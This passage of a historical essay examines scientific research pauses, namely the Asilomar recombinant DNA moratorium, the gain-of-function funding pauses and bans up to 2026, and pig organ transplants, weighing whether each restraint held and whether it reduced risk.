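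Berg's decision to give up a tumour virus experiment did not stop others from planning similar ones. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that two years later, some scientists who asked for plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg recalled callers describing "some kind of horror experiment" whose risks they hadn't considered.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which historians call the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

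- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For other animal DNA, the 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. It acknowledged that its concerns were based on judgments about potential risks, since there was little data on actual ones.

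Nobody enforced the pause, but Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed it. She notes that the scientists who called for it kept the list of experiments short, partly to make it acceptable. Compliance may have been good partly because the pause demanded little, as with the treaties that Downs and colleagues studied. But the pause did stop work that people wanted to do. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside his own polio studies, and the requests for plasmids show that others were planning tumour virus experiments.

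### What stopped, what waited and what carried on

The pause lasted seven months in its original form. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. Scientists have modelled later pauses on this meeting. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the safeguards, matching four levels of containment to the estimated risk. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on leaving. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria and plasmids that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory.

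The conference allowed most of the deferred experiments under certain conditions. Scientists could clone animal virus genes at the third containment level, usually in weakened bacteria, and could extend the antibiotic resistance of human pathogens at the third or fourth. The conference again deferred work with toxin genes and highly dangerous pathogens, with no end date. It was stricter than the Berg letter about random fragments of DNA from mammals and birds. Scientists now needed both third-level containment and weakened bacteria, which biologists were still developing.

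NIH adopted interim rules the day after the conference and full guidelines on 23 June 1976. It made the guidelines a condition of its grants and labelled the four levels P1 to P4. Johnson, writing about human insulin, treats the guidelines as the end of a two-year moratorium. Two years is about right for the more heavily restricted work, but too long for experiments that could resume in 1975. It is too short for some laboratories, because well into 1977 NIH was still certifying the plasmids they wanted to use.

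NIH began relaxing its rules for DNA from higher organisms in late 1978. Biologists had found that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria were unlikely to make working proteins from stray fragments. Political conditions also favored looser rules. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research by 1978, but none became law, and Berg thought the prospect of commercial products had ended interest in a ban. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the controversy wound down in 1979–81. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

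Scientists abandoned little research for good. Mertz left recombinant DNA research, but others in the field soon adopted the methods she had developed. Experiments outside the two deferred types continued during the pause, although Berg and colleagues described this work as more limited than before.

Commercial plans also continued. Stanford filed its patent application for the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, four months after both inventors had signed the Berg letter. The university had to file within a year of their first paper, and that deadline was close. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, recorded that his colleagues worried about seeking a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Cohen later argued that Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of a licence. In March 1975 the US patent office provisionally accepted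 most of the claims to the method, and a year later Boyer co-founded Genentech to make medicines with it.

### The race to make human insulin

The clearest evidence that the rules changed how scientists worked comes from three groups trying to make human insulin in bacteria. Diabetics then relied on insulin from animals, and a bacterial source of human insulin promised large profits.

Researchers could get the insulin gene from nature by extracting the messenger molecules that insulin-producing cells make from it, copying them back into DNA and inserting the copies into bacteria. The sample could also include unknown pieces of animal or viral DNA, which the guidelines were designed to contain. Cloning human insulin DNA this way required a P4 facility, the strictest level, and few laboratories had one. Researchers could also build the gene from chemicals. Three DNA letters code for each amino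 acid in a protein, so a chemist who knows the protein's sequence can write a gene for it. Insulin has 51 amino acids, so its gene needs 153 letters, plus a few to mark where reading starts and stops. A gene built this way contains no unknown DNA, so the guidelines hardly restricted it.

At UCSF, a team in Howard Goodman's laboratory took the natural route and began with rats, for which the rules were less strict. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich used the plasmid pBR322, which NIH had approved but not yet certified. He had missed the distinction. Yi writes that the team learned of the breach on 4 February but kept studying the clones until early March, though accounts differ on the date. The team later destroyed the clones and published a version of the experiment with a certified plasmid. Some colleagues doubted that they could have redone the work in the three weeks since that plasmid was certified.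 An observer in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Two years of competition for a valuable product had weakened the near-perfect compliance of 1974.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard moved its work abroad. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had banned P4 research, and Gilbert feared that local rules would delay him. He arranged through the new company Biogen to work at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research laboratory, which had the containment he needed. According to Yi, the group cloned only rat genes there. Cambridge's rules displaced the work, but to a much more secure building, which is what critics worried about escaping organisms would have wanted.

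To build Genentech's insulin gene, Boyer hired Keiichi Itakura, a chemist, and Arthur Riggs, a biologist, both at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. They first made a gene for somatostatin, a hormone of only 14 amino acids. The team announced in December 1977 that bacteria had produced somatostatin, and by September 1978 it had bacterial human insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech.

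Yi argues that without Asilomar another group might have won. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and Riggs recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Riggs was speaking in 2005, almost thirty years later, but he had no obvious reason to give regulators credit for his own method. Genentech was a private company, but much of its early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory, so it could not ignore the NIH rules. Yi also suggests that breaches of the rules discouraged Boyer from taking the natural route. The UCSF breach was probably not decisive, because by Yi's dates Boyer approached the two men in the same month the team discovered it.

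Technical reasons also favoured the synthetic gene. Riggs and Itakura had already worked with Boyer on cloning short pieces of synthetic DNA. They had thought of making insulin this way, and NIH had rejected their request for money to try somatostatin, before Genentech paid for the work. A designed gene codes only for the parts of insulin that patients need, whereas the natural gene also codes for segments that human cells later trim off. Synthesis also avoids the interruptions in animal genes, but this gave Genentech little advantage over its rivals, because copying from messenger molecules avoids them too.

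A case study in the Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes part of the outcome to the different incentives of university and industrial researchers. Genentech needed a product, while its academic rivals also wanted to understand how the natural gene worked, which they could not learn from a synthetic gene.

The synthetic method was already promising, but the guidelines probably made it the obvious choice for human insulin. That may have decided the winner, since teams using the natural gene had to find a P4 laboratory. The guidelines' effect on methods was short-lived. Biologists raced to clone natural animal genes in the early 1980s, after NIH had relaxed its rules, as one would expect if the rules had been holding some of them back. Building genes from chemicals was also much harder for longer proteins.

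### Local rules in Cambridge

The NIH guidelines took effect just as scientists lost control of the debate in Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called public hearings in June 1976. The universities stopped P3 work while a board of residents studied the risks, and the city council allowed the work to resume in February 1977. The council's ordinance banned P4 research and set up a city committee to oversee other recombinant DNA work. Time called the new standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, but the city's health commissioner knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions.

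Cambridge's rules hindered research at first. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that he couldn't do experiments the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists borrowed lab space at MIT and in New York. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the rules later helped the biotechnology industry settle in the city. Cambridge and its neighbours now have the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

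Scheffler's best evidence comes from Biogen's internal documents. In 1980, when the company was choosing a site for its American laboratory, one of its executives acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than elsewhere in the country. He or she preferred it anyway because the city had already settled its dispute over recombinant DNA, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities". *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980), an article in the Harvard Crimson, reported the same reasoning. Biogen discovered that the city had repealed its ordinance by accident in 1978, and helped revive it. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted having to renew its permit every year, because the city could then have shut down a laboratory that had cost millions of dollars.

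Uncertainty about regulation made it hard for the Genetics Institute, a company founded by a Harvard biologist, to find a site. It first chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, but withdrew after about 200 residents came to a meeting on the plan and the city considered a complete ban. It then opened a laboratory in Boston after another fight, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Because a specialised laboratory is hard to convert to other uses, banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a company.

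A simpler explanation for why these companies came to the area is that their founders worked at Harvard and MIT. Biogen's American advisers called closeness to one of them "of key importance". The universities could explain the whole cluster's location, while the rules explain why companies chose Cambridge over a town ten minutes away. Cities were also growing more interested in laboratories because a 1980 state law had limited their property tax income. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the company, but would "roast" him in public.

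In California, some companies looked for cities with looser rules and the industry still grew quickly, so strict local rules were not necessary for growth. In Massachusetts, companies without settled rules to plan around faced neighbours who had not yet decided what they would allow. The public fear that made settled rules valuable came partly from the scientists' own warnings. Scheffler has good evidence that regulation helped companies once that fear existed, but not that they would have done worse if nobody had raised the alarm.

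### What the organisers left off the agenda

At the opening session, Baltimore told participants not to discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses of the technique. Commerce also received little attention. Critics such as the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky objected that scientists had limited the meeting to the hazards of experiments they wanted to do. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, offered to speak about eugenics and who should control the research, but the organisers did not invite him. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets that Matthew Meselson, a campaigner against biological weapons, was absent, because he would have helped participants understand that threat.

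Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, replied that they had deliberately narrowed the agenda because they had little time and the ethical questions concerned speculative, distant applications, whereas scientists were ready to do the risky experiments at once. Berg and Baltimore have also said that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, on which evidence could lead people to agree.

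This defence is reasonable for human genetic engineering, which nobody could do in 1975, but weaker for commerce. Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the conference, and Berg knew about it and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When one of Cohen's co-authors asked him about the patent there, Cohen refused to discuss it. The organisers did foresee problems with industrial production and deferred some experiments in batches of more than ten litres. But the NIH rules that followed did not bind private companies, which soon did most of the work. Companies seem to have followed the rules anyway, which Grace attributes to social pressure. They also had more money than universities to spend on safety.

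### Whether the pause reduced risk

Grace studied Asilomar as a possible precedent for AI safety and asked whether it had prevented any harm. It probably had not, because the dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health. The precautions probably don't explain that record, because if they had been preventing accidents, harm should have become more common once NIH relaxed them.

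A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so Grace also asks how much the rules would have helped against a real one. They would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. The benefit depends on how bad a single escape would be. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better containment halves the rate. The rules would prevent half of the illness if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by about a month.

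It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the evidence had looked worse. Several admitted that people tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Many wanted to avoid legislation, and on the last evening of the conference lawyers frightened them by talking about personal liability. Those motives gave them reasons to adopt rules, but also to choose rules that would let the work continue. The seven-month pause shows that a small field could agree to postpone some experiments, which is much easier than giving up a whole technique.

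The pause improved ordinary laboratory safety. Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many early researchers were biochemists with little training in handling microbes, and some still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth. When Berg had his staff tested after an earlier meeting in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had entered their bodies, though none became ill. But Baltimore thought that worry about engineered organisms had drawn attention away from natural ones, which in his view still made better weapons.

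## Whether repeated pauses reduced dangerous pathogen experiments

Biologists resumed most recombinant DNA work within months of Asilomar, and the argument over it had faded by about 1980. The dispute over making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them has not been settled. Since 2012, virologists who do this work have faced a voluntary pause, a US funding pause, a review system, a suspension by presidential order and a ban on federal money. Their experiments are a small part of gain-of-function research. They alter a virus that already worries them, usually an influenza virus or a coronavirus, and test whether it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. They hope to recognise a threat before it appears in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape or that someone will copy it to cause harm.

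### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In late 2011 it emerged that groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. On 20 January 2012 the two men and 37 colleagues promised to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. The discussion took longer than planned, and they did not end the pause until January 2013. Scientists who relied on American money waited a few more weeks for new federal funding rules.

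The signatories appear to have kept their promise, but there is no good count of the work they gave up. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm and published them during the pause, so they lost only about a year of follow-up work. A Chinese group published similar experiments in May 2013. This shows that laboratories that didn't depend on American money had the skill to do such work, but the paper came out too soon after the pause to be good evidence that work had moved to them.

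The next pause came in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. Francis Collins, who directed NIH at the time, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had then exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 stayed stopped, some for as long as three years.

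NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Under the system that replaced it, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals and could approve them. By early 2019 it had approved two influenza projects, including work that Kawaoka had to set aside in 2014. There seems to be no full public account of what happened to the other halted projects.

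The panel reviewed very few proposals, apparently only three in its first five years. The system may have deterred scientists from proposing such work, or officials may have rarely sent proposals to the panel. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives some support to the second explanation. GAO urged HHS in 2023 to standardise the terms it used to identify proposals for review, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

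Officials also had to decide which work the 2014 pause covered. In 2016 NIH asked whether it applied to a coronavirus grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and accepted the group's argument that it did not. Such decisions help explain why critics, as Reason (2025) reports, complain that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments. That complaint is too sweeping for the 2014 pause, since 11 projects stayed stopped, but a funder that interprets its own restriction can make it much narrower than it appears.

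### Suspension in 2025 and prohibition in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further, telling agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ended support for projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. Nearly half of the projects halted in 2014 had won exemptions, but this time NIH said it would not consider any exemption requests.

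NIH then widened the suspension. According to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute had listed every project that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH called the removals inappropriate, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, directed staff to submit the full list. NIH read the order as requiring a project to stop if it might qualify, even if the specialists who had examined it thought it did not.

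Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually regard it as a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Some other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story.

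The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. It bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". It covers any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or materials, whereas earlier rules focused on listed agents or pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

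A single independent board must review projects that might fall under the ban. The 2017 panel could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it, but the new board can clear a project only by finding that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research, and the scientists must plan in advance how to keep it from becoming so. Officials are also supposed to weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and drugs, though, when they decide whether the harm would be significant. The strictness of the ban will therefore depend a great deal on who sits on the board.

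CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to tell universities how to comply. Counted from the policy's date, those deadlines fell on about 18 October and 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of new rules for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes, and neither the board nor NIH's guidance appears to have been made public. The new system therefore doesn't seem to have started on time.

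The suspended projects have not resumed in the meantime. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes their resumption depend on both the guidance and the board, so a missed deadline prolongs the suspension. By late November 2026, the suspension had lasted about 17 months, longer than the voluntary pause of 2012.

| Intervention | Projects stopped | Exempted | Resumed |
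|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary H5N1 pause, January 2012 | No count; 39 scientists signed | None needed, as nobody enforced it | From early 2013 |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | 21 | 10 | At least one influenza project after 2017; no full count of the other 10 |
| Executive order, May 2025 | More than 40 | NIH refused all requests | None reported by late November 2026 |
| Prohibition, July 2026 | Keeps the 2025 suspensions in place | The board may clear work that it finds is not dangerous | No decisions reported |

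### Why the totals cannot settle it

These counts of stopped projects don't measure how much dangerous work officials prevented. The 2025 suspension affected about twice as many projects as the 2014 pause, but it may have reduced pandemic risk by less if half of the suspended awards concern tuberculosis. Counting papers instead doesn't solve the problem, because so few papers describe the disputed experiments.

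Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has mapped roughly 7,000 papers on gain- and loss-of-function research. Loss-of-function experiments remove or weaken a trait, so many of these papers describe work that nobody wanted to ban. If each of the 11 projects that remained halted after 2014 would have led to two papers a year, the pause prevented 66 papers over three years, less than 1% of the total. Ordinary year-to-year variation would easily hide a drop that small.

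Gene Godbold and colleagues made a stricter count in 2026, summarised in *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) by a writer who has worked with some of them for more than 15 years. They started with 20,099 papers that used "gain of function" in the title or abstract. More than 73% concerned mutations in human genes and involved no microbe. Software and then human readers narrowed the rest to 145 papers that might describe dangerous work, 86 of them experimental. Most of those 86 examined drug resistance in bacteria and fungi, and only 15 met the government's criteria, about one in 1,340 of the original papers.

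With numbers that small, a ban could halve the dangerous work without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose the 15 papers had come out at a steady rate of one a year, and a ban cut the rate to one every two years. Over the next four years an analyst would expect two papers instead of four. But if the ban had no effect and papers appeared independently of one another, the chance of seeing two or fewer in four years would still be

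e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.24

or nearly one in four. Even if the ban stopped everything, an analyst would need about three years without a single paper before chance became an unlikely explanation (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Work finished before the ban would also go on appearing in journals for a year or so.

A search for "gain of function" also misses most of the relevant work. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which scientists had given a microbe a new disease-causing function taken from another organism, and only 12 used the term or its abbreviation in the title or abstract. The search would miss even more if scientists dropped the term to avoid attention from politicians.

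Experts also disagree about what to count. Three biodefence specialists, each with more than 15 years' experience, read 22 papers on viruses for the same review. They agreed that nine were dangerous gain-of-function research and that six were not, but split on the other seven. The true number could therefore be from nine to 16. That uncertainty is larger than the effect of most of the policies under discussion.

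Researchers could use a difference-in-differences study to estimate the effect of the 2014 pause, because it covered only three groups of viruses and left others for comparison. The 2026 policy covers every pathogen that federally funded scientists study, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

### Whether the work moved

The 2026 policy bans only federal funding. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop all such work by American organisations, according to a footnote in the policy. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy only encourages organisations that take no federal money to follow the rules, and warns that not doing so may harm their chances of getting it later. Purely computational research can still receive federal funding unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns,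 so some scientists may be able to study the same questions with computer models.

In 2022, Boston University scientists tested an altered coronavirus without asking NIH for clearance, and the university said it had paid for the disputed experiments itself. No pause had pushed the scientists to private funding, so the case is evidence that such work can be privately funded, but not that pauses drive researchers to do this. No study seems to have traced a project halted in 2014 or 2025 to a private funder or a foreign laboratory.

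Little of the work probably moved elsewhere after the 2014 pause. It requires expensive high-containment laboratories and specialised staff, and the pause covered foreign scientists who used American grants, including Fouchier's group. A laboratory that already had another government's support could continue, but few could replace an NIH grant quickly. The 2026 policy gives American universities another reason not to seek other funding for such work, because the government can withdraw federal funds from those that break the reporting rules. That penalty is a much weaker deterrent for a company with no federal grants.

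### Whether scientists avoided lawful work

Restrictions can also reduce research they don't cover, if scientists aren't sure what the rules cover. The 2026 policy requires scientists to state in writing whether a proposal might count as dangerous. If a project unexpectedly turns out to count as dangerous, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say a project raises no concern. Those who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

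A laboratory that receives $1 million a year in federal grants would lose $5 million if it were excluded for five years. If its director thinks a planned experiment has a 2% chance of leading to that exclusion, the expected loss is $100,000. The director might sensibly drop a legal, useful experiment worth less than that, or replace it with one in a harmless organism. Universities may be even more cautious, because a violation by one scientist can count against the whole institution.

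Scientists on both sides of the older debate expect this to happen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist now at Stanford, has pressed for stricter control of dangerous pathogen research for years. He told *Science* that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Both worried that vague wording would hold back studies with almost no risk of causing disease. Lipsitch's concern is more telling because he had wanted tighter rules.

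There is less evidence that scientists have left the field. Virologists have warned since the earlier pauses that students would choose safer subjects, but these warnings come mostly from people who oppose the rules and rarely include numbers. Other causes are also hard to rule out. Many virologists received threats during the pandemic, and NIH cut or froze many grants in unrelated fields in 2025, so someone who left virology that year had several possible reasons. A convincing test would compare scientists who worked on the restricted pathogens with other virologists who faced the same threats and funding conditions. The suspension of the tuberculosis and antibody projects shows that the 2025 order stopped work very different from the experiments that had alarmed critics. But NIH stopped those projects itself, so they provide little evidence of what scientists gave up by choice.

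### What the stopped experiments were worth

Defenders of the research argue that similar changes to viruses occur in nature all the time. According to GAO, a natural mutation in H5N1 led to a deadly outbreak in Hong Kong in 1997, where people caught the virus directly from live poultry. If scientists know which changes make a virus more dangerous, they can look for them in samples from farms and wild birds and begin work on vaccines sooner. The American Society for Microbiology said in July 2026 that shutting down the categories of research in the new policy "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer buildings and better training instead.

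Critics answer that this knowledge has rarely changed what health officials do. Most countries test too few animals to catch a dangerous virus before it spreads, and a mutation that matters in one strain may have little effect in another. Vaccine makers mostly start from viruses that are already circulating. Critics also say that scientists can learn much of this from safer experiments, such as work with parts of a virus that can't cause an infection.

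GAO reviewed publications from 2019 to 2024 on the results of this research. It found that the experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but that there was no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for COVID-19. There was much broader agreement that the research carried safety and security risks. The evidence for these findings is thin. Seven of the 11 relevant publications were commentaries and only two were research articles. GAO also interviewed eight experts, but they were not a representative sample. The report supports the critics' view that nobody has demonstrated large practical benefits, but disagreement among commentators doesn't prove that the benefits are small.

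In 2014, officials who had just halted 21 projects reviewed them and let ten continue, including five on MERS, a disease that had recently appeared and had no vaccine. The government evidently thought some of the work was worth doing. These exemptions also suggest that the pause was at first too broad, which makes the refusal in 2025 to consider exemptions seem more harmful.

Much of the disagreement is about the probability of an accident. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, mostly because of a very small chance of a very large pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, stopping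 one such laboratory for three years would save 6,000 lives on average, which would outweigh almost any demonstrated benefit. On Fouchier's figure, it would save practically none. The pause would prevent the same number of papers in either case, so counting them does not measure its value.

### Argument, accidents and the pandemic

By 2012 critics had made most of the main arguments against these experiments, and scientists had responded with a pause that they soon ended. The federal government paused funding in October 2014, after a summer in which government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox. Officials cited those incidents when they announced the pause. Lipsitch and other scientists had called for a halt that July, so critics already had a specific proposal, but the accidents probably determined the timing.

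COVID-19 had a larger effect. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. Trump's two terms allow a rough comparison. His first administration lifted the funding pause in 2017 and let the riskiest experiments proceed after review, but his second banned federal funding for them. The basic arguments about escape and misuse had hardly changed in between, but a pandemic had killed millions of people. Party politics alone can't explain the reversal, since the same president was in office both times.

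Politics shaped the government's response. On 29 July 2026, the day after the policy came out, Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to answer dozens of questions about his handling of the pandemic. The hearing came too late to influence the policy, but it shows how closely the subject had become tied to blame for COVID-19. Rand Paul, a Republican senator and one of Fauci's fiercest critics, had sponsored U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would set up a separate board for high-risk research.

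The critics' influence is easier to see in the wording of the 2025 order. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* points out that the order's seven outcomes come from a 2012 federal policy on research that people could misuse. An experiment on that list needed extra oversight under the earlier policy and can lose its funding under the new one. The independent board likewise addresses an old complaint that agencies were judging the risks of work they wanted to pay for.

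Without COVID-19, the United States would probably have kept tightening its reviews without banning the work. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that extended review to more pathogens and experiments, and it was due to take effect the day after Trump signed his order. That policy also followed the pandemic, so it is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without one. But it was closer to what most scientific critics had been asking for than the prohibition that replaced it. Even Lipsitch fears the prohibition could be too strict.

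## Whether restraint holds once a technique works

Virologists could already do the experiments that alarmed their critics. In other disputes, critics object to something that nobody can yet do, or do well, so it is hard to tell whether the objection or the difficulty is stopping scientists. The return test helps to tell which once the technique works. Pig organ transplants, human cloning, embryo editing and mirror bacteria are at different stages of this test. Surgeons now transplant pig kidneys into patients, as companies hoped to do in the 1990s, but nobody is close to building a mirror bacterium.

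### Pig organs

Many people die waiting for a kidney or a heart, and a pig's organs are about the right size for a person. By the mid-1990s several companies were trying to develop pig organs for permanent transplant into patients. Imutran, a British company owned by the Swiss drug maker Novartis, bred pigs with a human gene that protected their organs from part of the human immune system.

The main objection to pig-to-human transplants was the risk to people other than the patient. Every pig inherits DNA copies of retroviruses that infected its ancestors, so breeders can't keep a herd free of them as they can with ordinary infections. In 1997 Robin Weiss and colleagues in London reported that these viruses could pass from pig cells to human cells in a dish. Critics could imagine a transplant patient starting an epidemic, because HIV had come from another primate and transplant patients take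 drugs that suppress their immune systems. Early in 1998 Fritz Bach, a transplant researcher at Harvard, and several colleagues called for a moratorium until the public had debated the risk. They argued that a patient can accept such a danger only for himself. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked for a moratorium a year later.

Novartis closed Imutran in 2000 and moved the remaining work to a small joint venture in Massachusetts, which lasted only a few years. Other companies also withdrew. Criticism may not fully explain these decisions, because the companies had also run into a technical problem. Human blood contains antibodies to a sugar on the surface of pig cells. The antibodies attach to a transplanted organ within minutes and can destroy it within hours. Imutran's added gene largely prevented this, but a slower form of rejection usually killed the organ within days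 or weeks. Even the longest-lasting pig kidneys in Imutran's monkeys survived only about three months.

The timing suggests that rejection mattered more than the viruses. Novartis kept paying for three years after Weiss's result, while the evidence about the viruses became more reassuring. A 1999 study of 160 people treated with living pig tissue found no sign that the viruses had infected any of them. If fear of the viruses had been the main reason to leave, Novartis would more likely have left in 1998. Concern about the viruses still made the business less attractive, because regulators wanted to monitor patients for life.

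The objection had a clearer effect on transplants of pig cells, which are easier to shield from the immune system than whole organs. New Zealand's authorities halted a trial of insulin-producing pig cells in the 1990s because of the viruses. The company behind it ran a trial in Russia in 2007, and New Zealand allowed a new one soon afterwards.

Work on pig organ transplants revived when scientists learned to alter pig genes. In 2002 two groups produced cloned piglets with one of the two copies of the gene for the troublesome sugar disabled. After 2012 the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to change many genes in one animal. George Church of Harvard and his colleagues used it in 2015 to disable all 62 copies of the retroviruses in a line of pig cells, and live piglets without working copies followed in 2017. Church co-founded the company eGenesis,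 whose donor pigs carry 69 edits. Of these, 59 disable the viruses and ten address rejection and related problems.

eGenesis is therefore not a clean test of whether restraint holds once a technique works, because gene editing addressed the ethical objection as well as the technical one. But its main competitor, United Therapeutics, uses pigs with ten edits, none of which disables the retroviruses. If the retroviruses had been what held surgeons back, only organs from pigs with the viruses disabled should have reached patients. Both kinds did, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a formal trial of the United Therapeutics kidney in February 2025, about seven months before it cleared one by eGenesis. So rejection was probably what kept surgeons from transplanting whole pig organs. The ethical objection had also weakened by then, because decades of monitoring had found no patient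 infected with the retroviruses.

Critics had reason to worry about pig viruses in general. David Bennett received a pig heart in Maryland in 2022 and died two months later. The heart carried a different pig virus, which the breeders' screening had missed. There is no evidence that the virus spread to anyone else.

Rejection is still a problem, though a smaller one. *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026) reports that an edited kidney kept Tim Andrews off dialysis for 271 days, and that he was the first person to use a pig kidney as a bridge to a human one. Researchers quoted in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant* (Miller, 2026) hope that other patients can use pig kidneys in the same way. This goal is more modest than the permanent replacement that companies had in mind in the 1990s.

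The alarm probably delayed the field, because fewer companies were paying for work on organ rejection in the 2000s. But CRISPR came from research on bacteria and did not depend on pig transplant research. Without the alarm, surgeons might have transplanted pig organs into patients some years earlier, though probably not decades earlier.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an udder cell of an adult ewe. They removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with the udder cell and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb born from the 277 eggs they fused.

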